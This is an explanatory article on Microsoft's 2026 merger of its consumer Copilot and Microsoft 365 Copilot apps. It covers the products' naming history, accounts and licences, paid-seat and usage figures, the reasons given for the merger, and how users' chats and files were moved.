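# Microsoft's merger of its consumer Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot apps (2026)

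## The two Copilot apps before August 2026

In mid-August 2026, Microsoft began to replace two AI assistants, the consumer Copilot app and the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, with a single app called Copilot. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps*, reported that the change reached a small group of users first and would affect users of the consumer app most. Personal and work accounts stay separate in the merged app.

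Copilot is Microsoft's brand for assistants that run on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The brand covers more than the two apps. In a guide for administrators, Microsoft distinguished six products with Copilot in their names, including a coding assistant and a tool for security teams. The guide was also meant for people who had a Copilot installed but did not know which one.

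### What each app did

The consumer Copilot app was a free chatbot for private use. It answered questions from the web and made images. Microsoft suggested it for jobs like drafting an email or illustrating a birthday card, and warned people never to type sensitive or proprietary work information into it. The same assistant was available on its own website, in the Edge browser and through Bing. Podcasts, Group Chat and Deep Research, which wrote long reports from web sources, existed only on the consumer side. Neowin also listed Vision, which lets the assistant respond to what is on a user's screen, as a feature of the app.

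Sources differ on whether people had to sign in. Microsoft said the Windows and Mac versions required a Microsoft, Apple or Google account. *Microsoft 365 Copilot App vs Copilot App*, a comparison in Office Watch, an independent newsletter about Microsoft Office, described a personal Microsoft account as recommended but not required.

The Microsoft 365 Copilot app started as a hub for finding and opening files in the programs of Microsoft 365, a subscription that bundles Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and the Teams meeting program with online storage. By 2025 Microsoft was defining the app as "an everyday AI productivity app for work or school", a single place for search, chat and agents, which are assistants that someone has set up for a particular task. People could still open recent documents and launch the Office programs from it, although Office Watch found that the launcher opened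 the web version of a program even on a computer that had the desktop version.

Most users of the Microsoft 365 Copilot app had work or school accounts, but people could also open it with personal accounts. When Microsoft explained the merger to users in August 2026, it listed chat as a new feature for people who had been using the app without a subscription. Until then, they could not chat with Copilot in the app.

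The main difference between the apps was the data they used to answer questions. Employees whose organisation had bought the right licence could ask the Microsoft 365 Copilot app about company emails, meetings, chats and documents that their accounts could already access. The consumer app could not access an employer's files.

### How the names converged

Three products with separate histories ended up with almost the same name:

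- **The personal chatbot:** Bing Chat (February 2023), then Microsoft Copilot (November 2023).
- **The work chatbot:** Bing Chat Enterprise (July 2023), then Microsoft Copilot (November 2023), then Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat (January 2025).
- **The Office hub:** the Office app, then the Microsoft 365 app (from November 2022), then the Microsoft 365 Copilot app (January 2025).

Microsoft first renamed the hub for reasons unrelated to AI. It said Microsoft 365 had become its flagship suite, so the Office website would take that name in November 2022, and the Office apps for Windows and phones would follow from January 2023.

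The chatbots came from Bing. In July 2023, *Furthering our AI ambitions* (Mehdi and Spataro, 2023) announced Bing Chat Enterprise, a version of Bing Chat for employees in which Microsoft would neither save the chats nor train its models on them. It also priced Microsoft 365 Copilot, a separate product that worked inside the Office programs and drew on company data, at $30 per user per month. That November Microsoft gave Bing Chat and Bing Chat Enterprise the same name, Microsoft Copilot, although they remained different services. According to *Microsoft Changes Directions with Copilot Branding, Delivery Yet Again* (Foley, 2024), the main difference was that the former Enterprise version required a work sign-in and offered more functions and data protection in return.

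Microsoft released a standalone consumer Copilot app for phones in December 2023. In October 2024 it rebuilt the consumer service separately from Bing, with its own look and a conversational voice mode. This made the design of the consumer product less like that of the work product at about the time their names were becoming more similar.

The last name change caused the most confusion. In December 2024 Microsoft (2024) told administrators that the work chatbot would become Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and that the Microsoft 365 app would become Microsoft 365 Copilot, with a new icon. Microsoft said this would simplify the user experience. But Microsoft 365 Copilot was already the name of the $30 product, and people without that product used the app every day. Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 was rebranded as Microsoft 365 Copilot, stirring confusion for everyone* dated the start of the rollout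 to 15 January 2025 and quoted a commenter on a Reddit thread for system administrators, who found it strange to name an app for everybody after a separate paid function. Within days Windows Latest (2025) published a screenshot of a taskbar with both Copilot apps open and joked about how similar they were.

### App, account and licence

Much of the confusion comes from treating the app, the account and the licence as one thing. The app is the program a person opens. The account they sign in with determines whose data the assistant can access, and the licence somebody has paid for determines how much the assistant can do.

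Microsoft has two types of account. An individual owns a personal account, usually under a private email address, and can also sign in to it through Apple or Google. An organisation owns a work or school account and manages it through Microsoft Entra ID, an identity service. That account belongs to the organisation's tenant, a space in Microsoft's cloud that the organisation's administrators control.

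Which Copilot a person got often depended more on their account than on the app or website they chose. If someone tried to sign in to the consumer Copilot website with a work account, Microsoft redirected them to Copilot Chat, the basic chat for employees.

Microsoft included Copilot Chat at no additional cost in most of its business and school subscriptions, even those that consist of little more than Teams. The paid upgrade was the Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, an add-on that administrators assign to individual employees. Microsoft's *Flexible Copilot plans for every organization* lists it at $30 per user per month, the same price as in 2023. According to Microsoft, employees without the add-on could chat about the web and files they uploaded. The add-on extended this to meetings, emails, chats and stored files, and provided priority at busy times and advanced agents such as Analyst and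 Researcher, which writes reports.

In 2026, some employees without the add-on lost access to Copilot inside Word and Excel. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Is Removing Copilot Chat From Office Apps for Its Enterprise Customers* reported that from 15 April, unlicensed staff at organisations with more than 2,000 Microsoft 365 users would lose it in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote, about six months after Microsoft had introduced it there for free. The licensing consultancy found the 2,000-user threshold only in restricted notices to administrators, so ordinary employees had little chance of learning why Copilot had disappeared. Purdue University's *Microsoft removes in-app Copilot Chat features for non-licensed users* told staff that they kept Copilot in Outlook, where it could read their inbox and calendar, and that agents for creating Word, Excel and PowerPoint files remained available in the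 Microsoft 365 Copilot app.

Microsoft added labels under the user's name to help people tell which Copilot access they had. Microsoft's *What Copilot license do I have* explains three of them. "Copilot Chat (Basic)" means the employee has no add-on and no Copilot in those four programs. Despite its name, "M365 Copilot (Basic)" means the employee has no Microsoft 365 Copilot add-on licence, but does have standard access to Copilot in the programs. "M365 Copilot (Premium)" means the employee has the add-on.

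Microsoft 365 Personal, Family and Premium, which are subscriptions for individuals, all included Copilot in the Office programs. Personal and Family came with a monthly allowance of AI credits. Office Watch described this allowance, along with some features, as the real difference between those plans and Premium. Only the person who bought the subscription got these benefits, so relatives on a Family plan could use Word and Excel but not the Copilot inside them.

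By the early summer of 2026, then, access looked like this:

| User | Consumer Copilot app | Microsoft 365 Copilot app | Copilot inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free personal user | Yes: web chat, images, voice | Files and Office web programs, no chat | No |
| Microsoft 365 Personal, Family or Premium subscriber | Yes | Files and chat, within the plan's limits | Yes, for the subscription's owner only |
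| Employee with Copilot Chat | Only by signing in with a personal account | Files, plus chat about the web and uploaded files | Depends on the organisation |
| Employee with the Microsoft 365 Copilot licence | Only by signing in with a personal account | Files, plus chat about the web and company data, with advanced agents | Yes |

One person could easily fall into two rows. For example, an employee of a large American firm that pays for Microsoft 365 but not for the add-on would already have the consumer Copilot app on a Windows 11 laptop. Over the winter of 2025–26, Microsoft was also automatically installing the Microsoft 365 Copilot app on Windows computers with the business versions of the Office programs. The employee's taskbar would then hold two similar icons, as pictured in Office Watch's *Two Copilot Apps Become One*. Office Watch noted that the automatic installation did not apply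 in the European Economic Area and that administrators could opt out. PUPUWEB reported that Microsoft paused new automatic installations on 16 March 2026 and left existing copies in place.

In the consumer app, signed in with a personal account, the employee can make a podcast or request a Deep Research report. The work app, which uses the work account, has neither feature. Its closest equivalent to Deep Research is the Researcher agent, which requires the paid licence. The employee can open last week's budget spreadsheet in the work app but cannot find it in the consumer app. The consumer app also has no access to the employee's Teams meetings, and Copilot Chat can use only what the employee uploads. A colleague with the paid licence can get a summary of last week's meetings from the same work app.

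The University of North Dakota tells people on its *Microsoft 365 Copilot* help page to make sure they are using the right app on Windows.

### First steps towards one design

Microsoft began simplifying access to Copilot at work a year before the merger. Until the late summer of 2025, employees reached Copilot Chat on the web through one of two sites. Those whose organisation had pinned chat in the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, so that it always appeared in the menu, used the app's own site, at an address beginning "m365". Others used a standalone site at an address beginning "copilot". In August 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that it would close the standalone site and redirect its visitors to the app's site from mid-September. It explained that "having two separate entry points has created customer confusion".

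This modest change left the consumer website alone, and employees with the paid licence noticed nothing, but it made the Microsoft 365 Copilot app the place for work chat. As part of the merger, Microsoft (2026) brought back the address beginning "copilot" and redirected the "m365" address to it.

The redesign of May 2026 went further, making chat rather than files the main part of the Microsoft 365 Copilot app. It came two months after Microsoft reorganised its Copilot teams. The prompt box could now expand to fill the window and keep the formatting of pasted text. A collapsible pane on the left held agents and past conversations, and users could pin items they opened often. The launcher for Word, Excel and the other apps was reduced to a menu. A new Tasks tab listed jobs that Copilot was running over a longer period, such as scheduled chats. The Microsoft (2026) notice to administrators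 described a single switch, Work IQ, that replaced the separate controls for work and web answers. Work IQ was on by default and combined company data with the web, and turning it off left only the web.

*The redesigned Copilot*, a Microsoft post by the design chief Jon Friedman, claimed that the app loaded more than twice as fast. The evidence for that is good, since the company compared about 11 million users of the new version with about 11 million of the old one over a week in March. The claimed 10% improvement in response time applies only to the slowest 5% of chat requests. The finding that people thought the new app cleaner and more intuitive rests on 8 interviews and 79 survey responses, all from customers in a feedback programme.

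Members of Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme for new Copilot features, got the redesign in late May. Microsoft had planned to leave it off by default for everyone else in June. But when the worldwide rollout began on 22 June, the redesign was on by default, and users could switch back until 15 July (Microsoft, 2026). Organisations on the deferred schedule were to begin receiving it on 22 August.

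By that date the merger was already under way on phones and the web, so some offices were due to get the redesign and the new name within weeks of each other. Windows Central reported in *Microsoft begins unified Copilot app rollout* that consumer users should expect an interface closer to that of the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, while people who already used the work app would see little change beyond a shorter name and a logo almost identical to the old one.

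## Why Microsoft decided to merge the apps

Microsoft merged the teams behind its two assistants in March 2026, five months before it began to merge the apps. It gave some of its reasons publicly, but others came out only through leaks.

### From one team to one app

Until March 2026, separate divisions built the two products. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had led the consumer Copilot since 2024, when Microsoft hired him to run a new division, Microsoft AI. Rajesh Jha's division built Microsoft 365 Copilot, as well as Windows and Office. Jha announced his retirement on 12 March, and the reorganisation followed five days later. SAMexpert's *Microsoft's Copilot Reorganisation* (2026) counted it as the fifth restructuring of Microsoft's AI work in two and a half years.

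On 17 March Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, put Jacob Andreou in charge of both assistants. Andreou had worked on growth at the social media company Snap and then on products at Microsoft AI. Suleyman moved to building AI models. Nadella and Suleyman explained the change in two messages to staff, which Microsoft published as *Announcing Copilot leadership update*. Nadella argued that AI products were moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks with several steps, which cut across apps. He wanted to move "from a collection of great products to a truly integrated system". Suleyman wrote that he had been working for some time on a plan to unify the consumer and commercial sides, and added, "We all know this makes sense." Neither message announced a merged app or mentioned how many people used Copilot. *Microsoft Consolidates AI Leadership Towards a Unified Copilot Vision*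 (Parker, 2026) also cited pressure from customers, who had complained that the various Copilots were inconsistent.

In the same week, Microsoft began removing Copilot from places where users did not want it. On 20 March, Pavan Davuluri, who runs Windows, promised fewer "unnecessary Copilot entry points", citing feedback from users. Windows Latest's *Microsoft is slowly phasing out Copilot from some parts of Windows 11* (2026) reported that the "Ask Copilot" button then disappeared from the Snipping Tool and Photos apps. In Notepad, Microsoft removed the Copilot logo but kept the AI functions under the name Writing Tools. In early May, Asha Sharma, the head of Xbox, announced that Microsoft would wind down Copilot in Xbox's phone app and stop developing it for consoles. Andreou replied on X that it was critical to "remove Copilot from places where it doesn't live up to its promise", then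 deleted the post.

Holmes (2026), in *Microsoft Cuts Copilot Bloat*, a newsletter from the technology news site The Information, connected these removals with the reorganisation and expected more of them. Andreou's announcement of similar cuts to the consumer app two months later supports this reading. But the Notepad example suggests that Microsoft was removing Copilot labels from Windows more than it was removing AI.

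The first report of a single app came on 29 May. *Microsoft is building a super app* (Herrera, 2026) cited two anonymous people familiar with the project, which had the internal slogan "Delivering one Copilot". They described a "super app" that would combine Copilot's chat, the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, a tool called Cowork for multi-step tasks, and a new set of agents known internally as Autopilot. Users might be able to switch between a personal and a work Copilot inside it. The sources expected a launch by the end of the summer but warned that the plan could change. Microsoft declined to comment.

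Andreou's memo to staff followed on Thursday 2 July. The Information, which saw a copy, reported that Microsoft would merge the consumer and business apps and cut unwanted features to "earn the right to exist" in customers' eyes. The merged app would also offer coding tools and new agents that customers would pay extra for. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft follows Anthropic and OpenAI into the AI super app race*, Andreou also wrote that the team had "stripped out what wasn't working", including Podcasts and Copilot Labs, and that Copilot should focus on "real work". According to CXM's *Copilot Now Has to Earn Its Keep, Microsoft Tells Staff* (2026), 11,000 people were working on Copilot at the time.

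Nadella publicly confirmed the plan on 29 July, during Microsoft's quarterly conference call with investors. He promised to bring chat, Cowork, Autopilot and coding together by the end of September in "one 'super app' spanning both consumer and commercial experiences" (Microsoft, 2026). The merger that began in mid-August was therefore the first step towards a larger product. On 13 August, Microsoft told administrators that it was merging the apps to "simplify the Copilot experience for customers".

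Microsoft's public reasons for the merger were simplicity and support for tasks that span multiple apps. Fortune's anonymous sources said that customers disliked switching between Copilots, and the blunt judgment that some features had failed came from the leaked memo.

### How many employees have a paid licence

Much of the argument about Copilot in 2026 was over what fraction of Microsoft's business customers paid for it. Microsoft counts each paid licence as a "seat".

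In January 2026, Microsoft told investors for the first time how many paid Copilot seats it had. The total was 15 million, compared with more than 450 million paid commercial Microsoft 365 seats (Microsoft, 2026). *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026) puts the share of commercial subscribers with the add-on at 3.33%. The 15 million excluded consumer subscriptions and employees who used only the free Copilot Chat, of whom Microsoft said there were "multiples more".

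Microsoft (2026) raised the count to more than 20 million seats in April and to more than 30 million in July.

| Earnings call | Paid Copilot seats | Share of 450 million commercial seats |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2026 | 15 million | 3.3% |
| 29 April 2026 | Over 20 million | 4.4% |
| 29 July 2026 | Over 30 million | 6.7% |

The three percentages given in 2026 articles are the same calculation at three points in time, but they can look like competing estimates because some articles omit the date. The "less than 4.5%" in Herrera's May article matches the April seat count divided by the January total. The July share is probably a little too high, because commercial seats were growing by about 6% a year. At that pace, the January total would have grown to about 463 million by July, making the share 6.5%. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results*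 cautiously put it at less than 7%.

Several outlets misreported these numbers. IDM's *Copilot overhaul after weak global adoption* presented the 4.5% as a secret revealed by Andreou's memo, but Fortune had printed it five weeks before the memo, and anyone could have calculated it from Microsoft's own figures. CXM attributed it to Nadella. TechRadar applied the 3.3% to Copilot Chat users, a much smaller group than all commercial subscribers. Seats had doubled since January, not since April as *Copilot's Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams* (Law, 2026) reported.

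Microsoft added about 5 million Copilot seats between the January and April announcements and about 10 million between April and July. Much of the demand came from large orders. By July, NHS England was rolling out Copilot to 505,000 staff, and the bank HSBC had committed to 200,000 seats. Microsoft had also started selling E7, a business software bundle that includes Copilot, and said hundreds of customers had bought millions of E7 seats within two months.

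Not all of these customers paid $30 a month. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that follows the company, reported that many received discounts of 20 to 40%, which would lower the price to $18–$24. A seat is also only a licence that an employer has bought, and the employee may never use it.

### How often they use it

Only 20 to 30% of people with a paid Copilot licence used it in a given week. Digital Trends estimated that, across 20 million seats, this meant 4 to 6 million weekly users, or about 1% of all commercial subscribers (*Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it*).

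The origin of the range is uncertain. Digital Trends attributed it to "enterprise surveys", while IDM attributed it to Andreou's memo. The surveys are the more likely source, because IDM was wrong about the 4.5%. The source affects how reliable the figure is, because an internal count would cover every customer, while a survey covers only the organisations that answered, which Digital Trends did not identify.

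Microsoft described usage very differently. In April Nadella told investors that weekly engagement with Microsoft 365 Copilot had reached the level of Outlook, and in July that it was "on par with Outlook and Teams". According to Nadella, conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year. New customers also reached "high usage" within days, compared with months a year earlier. Microsoft defined high usage as more than 80% of a customer's users being active in a month.

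Whether these claims conflict with the 20 to 30% figure depends on what Nadella meant by "engagement", which he did not define. Suppose a company has 1,000 licences and 250 employees open Copilot in a typical week. Those 250 may well use Copilot as often as they use Outlook, so both statements can be true if Microsoft averages over them alone. They can hardly both be true if it averages over all 1,000, since most office workers open their email every week. The 80% threshold may also be compatible with the 20 to 30%, because it includes anyone who used Copilot at least once in a month. The fall from months to days concerns only customers that reached that threshold, and Nadella did not say how many had.

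Law made the related criticism that, within seven months, public discussion had moved from daily users of the consumer app to an outside estimate for that app, and then to weekly engagement with Microsoft 365 Copilot. These figures measure different things across two products, and nobody outside Microsoft could check the latest one. Even specialists confused the two products. SAMexpert compared a tenfold rise in daily users, which Nadella had reported for Microsoft 365 Copilot, with an estimate of 6 million daily users for the consumer app.

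The seat counts are the most reliable of these figures because Microsoft reported them to investors on a consistent basis. The evidence on use is too weak to establish either that most licences sat idle or that Copilot had become as habitual as email.

### The consumer app's small audience

Microsoft reported growth for the consumer app but not the total number of users. In January, Nadella said the app's daily users had nearly tripled in a year. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that it had about 6 million daily users in February, compared with 440 million for ChatGPT and 82 million for Google's Gemini. Both statements can be right, since an app that grew from 2 million daily users to 6 million would have tripled and still be much smaller than either competitor.

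Monthly figures show a similar gap. The Next Web's *Microsoft is killing its AI mascot, ten months after building it* (2026) cited a Sensor Tower estimate of about 38.5 million monthly users for the consumer Copilot in August. Sensor Tower (2026) announced in June that the ChatGPT app had reached a billion monthly users in May, and The American Bazaar quoted the firm's figures of more than 1.1 billion for ChatGPT and 662 million for Gemini. On these numbers, ChatGPT had about 29 times as many users as Copilot, and Gemini about 17 times.

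Such estimates need some caution because research firms cannot see Microsoft's records and instead scale up from a sample. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly series on chatbot apps, uses a panel of consumer devices in the United States. Few people in such a panel will have a small app, so estimates of its use are less certain. A count of phone users also misses anyone who opens Copilot in Windows or the Edge browser, and The Next Web did not specify whether the 38.5 million covered those users.

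Companies' own counts can also differ from outside estimates. Google reported 750 million monthly users for Gemini in February, according to Fortune (2026), more than Sensor Tower's estimate from June. By August, The Next Web put Gemini at a billion. Even if Sensor Tower had missed half of Copilot's users, though, ChatGPT would still have had about 14 times as many.

The most recent separate figure for the consumer app is worse. In its September edition, Apptopia estimated that daily US users of the phone app fell 84%, from 1.1 million in March to 181,000 in July. A general decline in chatbot use cannot account for this, since Apptopia found that combined use of the other apps was 13.9% below its May peak in August. Apptopia gave no cause for Copilot's fall. Its estimate covers only phones in one country, so it cannot be compared directly with the 38.5 million.

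The consumer product was also losing ground among people who pay for a chatbot. SAMexpert cited data from Recon Analytics, another research firm, in which Copilot's share of paying subscribers fell from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in January 2026. ChatGPT had 55.2% and Gemini 15.7%.

Consumer use of Copilot has been harder to track separately since the merger. In October, Nadella told investors that Copilot's daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year (*Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). He had just described Copilot as one product for commercial and consumer customers, and did not say whether the daily users included both. If they did, some of the growth may have come from accounts that Microsoft had moved from the old app. That month, The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* reported that ChatGPT had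 passed that mark.

### Four explanations

Commentators have given four main reasons for the merger: confused users, competition, pressure to sell paid plans and the weakness of the consumer app. All four have some support, but they explain different parts of what Microsoft did.

**Confusion** is the reason closest to the one Microsoft gave, and there is plenty of evidence that customers were confused. The products had similar names and icons, customers had complained that they were inconsistent, and Fortune's sources said Microsoft had found that people disliked moving between them. In the spring of 2026, the commentator Tey Bannerman counted 81 separate Copilot products. Holmes thought the count was inflated because it treated some pricing tiers as separate products, but two employees told Holmes that many Microsoft staff had noticed it.

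But the confusion began before 2026. Microsoft had made it much worse in January 2025 by renaming the Office hub, and could have reduced it at any time by choosing another name. The reorganisation helps explain why Microsoft waited. Herrera pointed out that having separate consumer and commercial teams had made it hard to pursue a common plan. Once Andreou ran both, no other executive had a rival app to defend. Confusion also cannot explain why Microsoft wanted to add coding and agents to the merged app, since these features make an app more complicated.

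Competition better explains those additions. OpenAI was planning to combine ChatGPT with its coding tool Codex and its web browser, and had already folded Operator, an agent that used websites, into ChatGPT. Anthropic had merged its own Cowork tool into the chat of its assistant Claude, and Google had moved specialised tools into Gemini. Buzz Manchester noted that OpenAI had also shut down its video generator Sora and its browser, ChatGPT Atlas. In his March message, Nadella had set the goal of "more coherent and competitive experiences", and in August Herrera described the super app as an attempt to compete better with Anthropic and OpenAI.

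Microsoft was clearly following its rivals, which were combining tools such as chat, coding and browsing around the same time. That trend gave it a reason to add GitHub Copilot and Cowork to the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, but it doesn't explain why Microsoft also combined a personal product with a work product. Microsoft could have added those tools without changing the consumer app.

**The need to sell paid plans** was on executives' minds. Microsoft spent $37.5 billion on data centres and other long-term assets in the last quarter of 2025, while only about 3% of its commercial subscribers had bought the Copilot add-on. Greg DeMichillie, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, told Foley that Office "isn't much of an advantage" in getting people to pay for AI. DeMichillie compared Microsoft with OpenAI, which had claimed about 35 million paying users the previous summer without having an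 office suite.

A product can succeed despite a low conversion rate, however, and Holmes, in *Microsoft Reveals It's the No. 2 Seller of AI Apps Behind OpenAI*, saw the same 15 million seats as a sign of success. Paid seats then doubled by July, before any customer had the merged app, so Microsoft did not need the merger to sell licences.

The financial motive is stronger for the paid extras that came next. In July Microsoft began charging for Cowork by usage, on top of the price per employee, and Nadella told investors that the company was moving to this mixed model more broadly. The agents in Andreou's memo would also cost extra. Microsoft can sell such extras more easily in an app that people already have open for chat. This is a good reason to build a super app for businesses, but it hardly explains including free personal users, who have no employer to pay for their agents.

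**The weakness of the consumer app** most directly explains why its users lost several features in the merger while the work app barely changed. Sensor Tower's low estimate for February predates the reorganisation, so Microsoft had reason to worry about the app by then. The collapse that Apptopia measured came too late to have caused the reorganisation, but it may have made the July decision to cut features easier. By then Suleyman, who had bet on a warm personality to set Copilot apart, no longer ran the product.

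Cost may also have been a reason for the merger. Holmes noted that running some of the Copilots was reducing Microsoft's profit margins, and that closing the ones nobody paid extra for could help. Microsoft was also short of computing capacity throughout the year and had to divide it between cloud customers and its own products. These reasons are inferred, since no public statement links either problem to the consumer app specifically.

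Microsoft could have closed the consumer app because of its low use and cost, but merging the apps allowed it to stay in the personal market for less money. The Microsoft 365 Copilot app already accepted personal accounts, and Microsoft 365 had nearly 95 million consumer subscribers by April. Moving the free users into that app let Microsoft stop developing a separate one for them and put them alongside its paying subscribers.

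## How users and their data were moved to the merged app

Microsoft kept the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, renamed it and moved the consumer app's users into it. People who already had the Microsoft 365 Copilot app on their phones got an ordinary update, while those who used the consumer app on their phones had to download a different app.

To move each user, Microsoft had to replace or update the app on their device and switch their account and stored chats to the merged app. It began the second step, the account update, on 18 August 2026 and worked through personal accounts in batches. The two steps did not always happen together, which may explain some of the problems users reported that autumn.

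### The schedule

Microsoft gave administrators a schedule on 13 August and revised it on 21 August. futurework.blog's *Microsoft Copilot app* (2026) preserves the original dates, and the later version of Microsoft's notice has the new ones.

| Change | Date given on 13 August | Date given on 21 August |
|---|---|---|
| Phone and web apps, worldwide | Mid-August | Mid-August |
| Windows and Mac apps, for organisations that opt in | Mid-August | Mid-August |
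| Redirect to the new web address, standard schedule | Late August | Early September |
| Windows and Mac apps, worldwide | Mid-September | Mid-September |
| Redirect to the new web address, deferred schedule | Late September | Late September |

Microsoft postponed the standard date for the redirect, saying it wanted customers to "have time to take action as appropriate". It did not change the deferred date, so organisations that had chosen to receive changes late now had about three weeks longer than everyone else, instead of about a month.

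These dates applied to the Microsoft 365 Copilot app. On a separate help page for users of the consumer app, Microsoft gave 18 August as the start of account updates but no end date. According to Office Watch, Microsoft had already started moving people in early August, beginning with a small group of Windows Insiders, the volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows.

The general release on Windows was due in mid-September. In *New CO-Pilot behavior starting today*, a thread on the Windows forum ElevenForum, a user wrote before 10 September that the Copilot app from the Microsoft Store had updated the previous day and no longer recalled past conversations. If this was the merged app, as it seems to have been, Microsoft was already moving some home users while most offices were still waiting.

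In a second notice, Microsoft invited administrators to try the new desktop app early, from 18 August, on selected Windows and Mac computers, except in what it called special cloud environments. It had rebuilt the app on Chromium, the open-source browser code behind Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge. Office Watch concluded that the new app was essentially the Copilot website in a separately installed wrapper, and wondered how much memory it would use.

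The early version did not always install smoothly. In *How to deploy the new Copilot desktop app to pilot users?*, Asböck (2026) described setting the required policies on a Windows computer, but the update never came. The computer had a copy of the Microsoft 365 Copilot app from the Microsoft Store. Asböck gave the update log to the AI assistant Claude, which suggested that the Edge updater Microsoft was using to deliver the new app had no record of the Store copy. Asböck removed that copy to force a fresh installation, and the new app then replaced the old one. The diagnosis is plausible, since the Store has its own update system, but it is based on one computer and an AI's reading of a log.

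Microsoft also gave organisations a way to stop a rollout that had already begun. Collab365's *Microsoft lets admins pause its unified Copilot rollout* described a Windows setting that keeps the merged app from reaching more computers but does not repair those that already have it.

### The new web address

In 2026, the web version of the Microsoft 365 Copilot app moved from m365.cloud.microsoft to copilot.cloud.microsoft, reversing the redirect that Microsoft had announced in 2025.

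The new redirect made this optional, because it would automatically take anyone who opened the old address to the new one. On 2 September, Office Watch found that the redirect was not yet working, although people could already open the new address directly. Office Watch still expected the change in late August, but by then Microsoft had moved it to early September.

Most organisations did not have to change their network settings. Both addresses belong to the cloud.microsoft domain, and Microsoft said that customers who had followed its recommended configuration already allowed traffic to the new address. Asböck's network monitor had recorded traffic to copilot.cloud.microsoft since 4 June, more than two months before the merger and well before Microsoft told people to use the address.

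Microsoft's guide for administrators listed copilot.microsoft.com, copilot.com, copilot.ai and two Bing pages as ways to reach the consumer Copilot with a personal account. Microsoft said it would automatically redirect web users to the updated version, and by October it was sending some of them to copilot.com.

### A free user on a phone

The merger requires the most from people who use the consumer Copilot app on a phone, sign in through Google and have no paid subscription.

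To continue using Copilot, Microsoft requires phone users of the consumer app to install the updated version from Apple's or Google's app store. They then sign in to the same account as before. Xcelcor's *Old Copilot chats must move by December 31* (2026), a guide from a consumer security site, tells people who signed in through Google or Apple to choose that option again. Someone who types another email address instead may open a different Microsoft account without the old chats.

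Chats move automatically after sign-in. Microsoft said that chats, images and "other content you've created with Copilot" would move, and that files would go to OneDrive, its online storage service. Projects from the old app are now under Notebooks in the left-hand menu. If old chats are missing, Microsoft advises checking the account, then closing and reopening the app. During the transfer, the app may show a link to the existing chats.

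Some material, mainly what people made with features that Microsoft retired, does not move in its original form. It is unclear what happens to Copilot's memory, the facts and preferences it keeps about a user between conversations. Xcelcor found that Microsoft's help pages ruled out moving memories saved by the Copilot Tasks feature but did not mention general memory. A user who had told Copilot about a food allergy may want to check whether the merged app still takes it into account.

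Desktop and web users only need to sign in. Microsoft moves them to the updated version and guides them through the process.

People using Copilot on a computer generally didn't need to do anything, but phone users had to download a new app or lose access to Copilot on their phones. Microsoft made the move sound simpler than this. Its August help page answered "No" to the question of whether people had to prepare, but elsewhere told phone users to download another app. Windows Central likewise told readers that their chats would carry over without any action.

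### Personal users of the Microsoft 365 Copilot app

People who already used the Microsoft 365 Copilot app with a personal account see much less change. The app stays on their device, with a new icon and some menu changes. On Windows, the taskbar icon may change too. On a phone, the update may install automatically, or they may have to install it from the app store.

Users whose accounts are already in the app that Microsoft kept don't have to move anything. The main change is that people without a Microsoft 365 subscription get free chat without changing anything in their accounts.

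### People who had both apps

If a person used both apps with the same personal account, Microsoft combines their chats and other content, and chats from both apps appear in one history. The user still has to install the new version on a phone that has the old consumer app, and should sign in with the account that holds the chats.

Microsoft combines chats from the two apps only when they belong to the same personal account. Many people used the consumer app privately and the Microsoft 365 Copilot app at work. They can now reach both accounts through one app if their employer permits it, but each account keeps its own chats.

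The phrase "your chats will be merged" could mislead an employee who has both work and personal accounts. If the employee opens the merged app with the work account and sees none of last month's private conversations, those conversations should still be in the personal account, which the employee can open with the account switcher. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Merges Copilot Apps Into a Single User Experience*, a report for readers in education, described combined histories as a change for personal users and separate accounts as a continuing rule.

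### Employees

An employee who used only the Microsoft 365 Copilot app sees the shorter name, the new icon and clearer signs of which account is open. Chats and company files stay where they were. The web address changes, and the new desktop program replaces the old one. Microsoft did not ask employees to do anything.

Administrators had somewhat more work than users. Campus Technology reported Microsoft's assurance that neither group needed to prepare. But in its notice to administrators, Microsoft recommended telling staff about the change and revising any training or help pages that used the old name, icon or address. futurework.blog pointed out that every screenshot in such material would be slightly out of date.

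Asböck advised organisations to update any training that explained the difference between the two apps. Rewriting this material may take longer than replacing screenshots. Staff no longer need to know which app to open, but they still need to know which account they are using.

### Where the files went

The consumer app had kept the files people uploaded and the images it made for them in its own storage. Microsoft moved these to OneDrive, where users can manage them on a phone, a computer or the web.

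Office Watch's *Microsoft’s Copilot Merge Eats Your OneDrive Space and Cuts Features* warned that Copilot files now count towards the same storage allowance as a person's documents and photos, which is 5 GB on a free account. Someone who had already used 4.8 GB would run out of space after saving 100 Copilot images of 2 MB each. Microsoft's August help page said that subscribers get more storage, but did not explain what would happen to Copilot files that did not fit.

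Office Watch saw the transfer as another way to sell storage, and noted that Microsoft had already put files from its Designer app and attachments from Outlook.com into OneDrive. The suspicion is understandable, because Microsoft mentioned the paid plans right after describing the transfer. A more ordinary explanation is that the merged app is designed to work with files in cloud storage, so keeping Copilot's files elsewhere would have preserved part of the old split. Office Watch also thought it useful to have all past images and uploads in one place instead of scattered through old chats.

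Most people are unlikely to notice the difference, since text chats are small and many users make few images. Users with nearly full free accounts and many images are more likely to have problems, but they can check their storage before moving and delete what they do not need.

### Free chat and its limits

The merger made free chat available to more people but may have tightened the limits for some who already had it. People from the consumer app kept free chat, image creation and file uploads, "subject to available capacity and limits". Someone who reaches a limit can wait or pay for a Microsoft 365 subscription, which also includes agents and help with longer tasks. Microsoft did not state on its August help page how many messages or images the free version allows.

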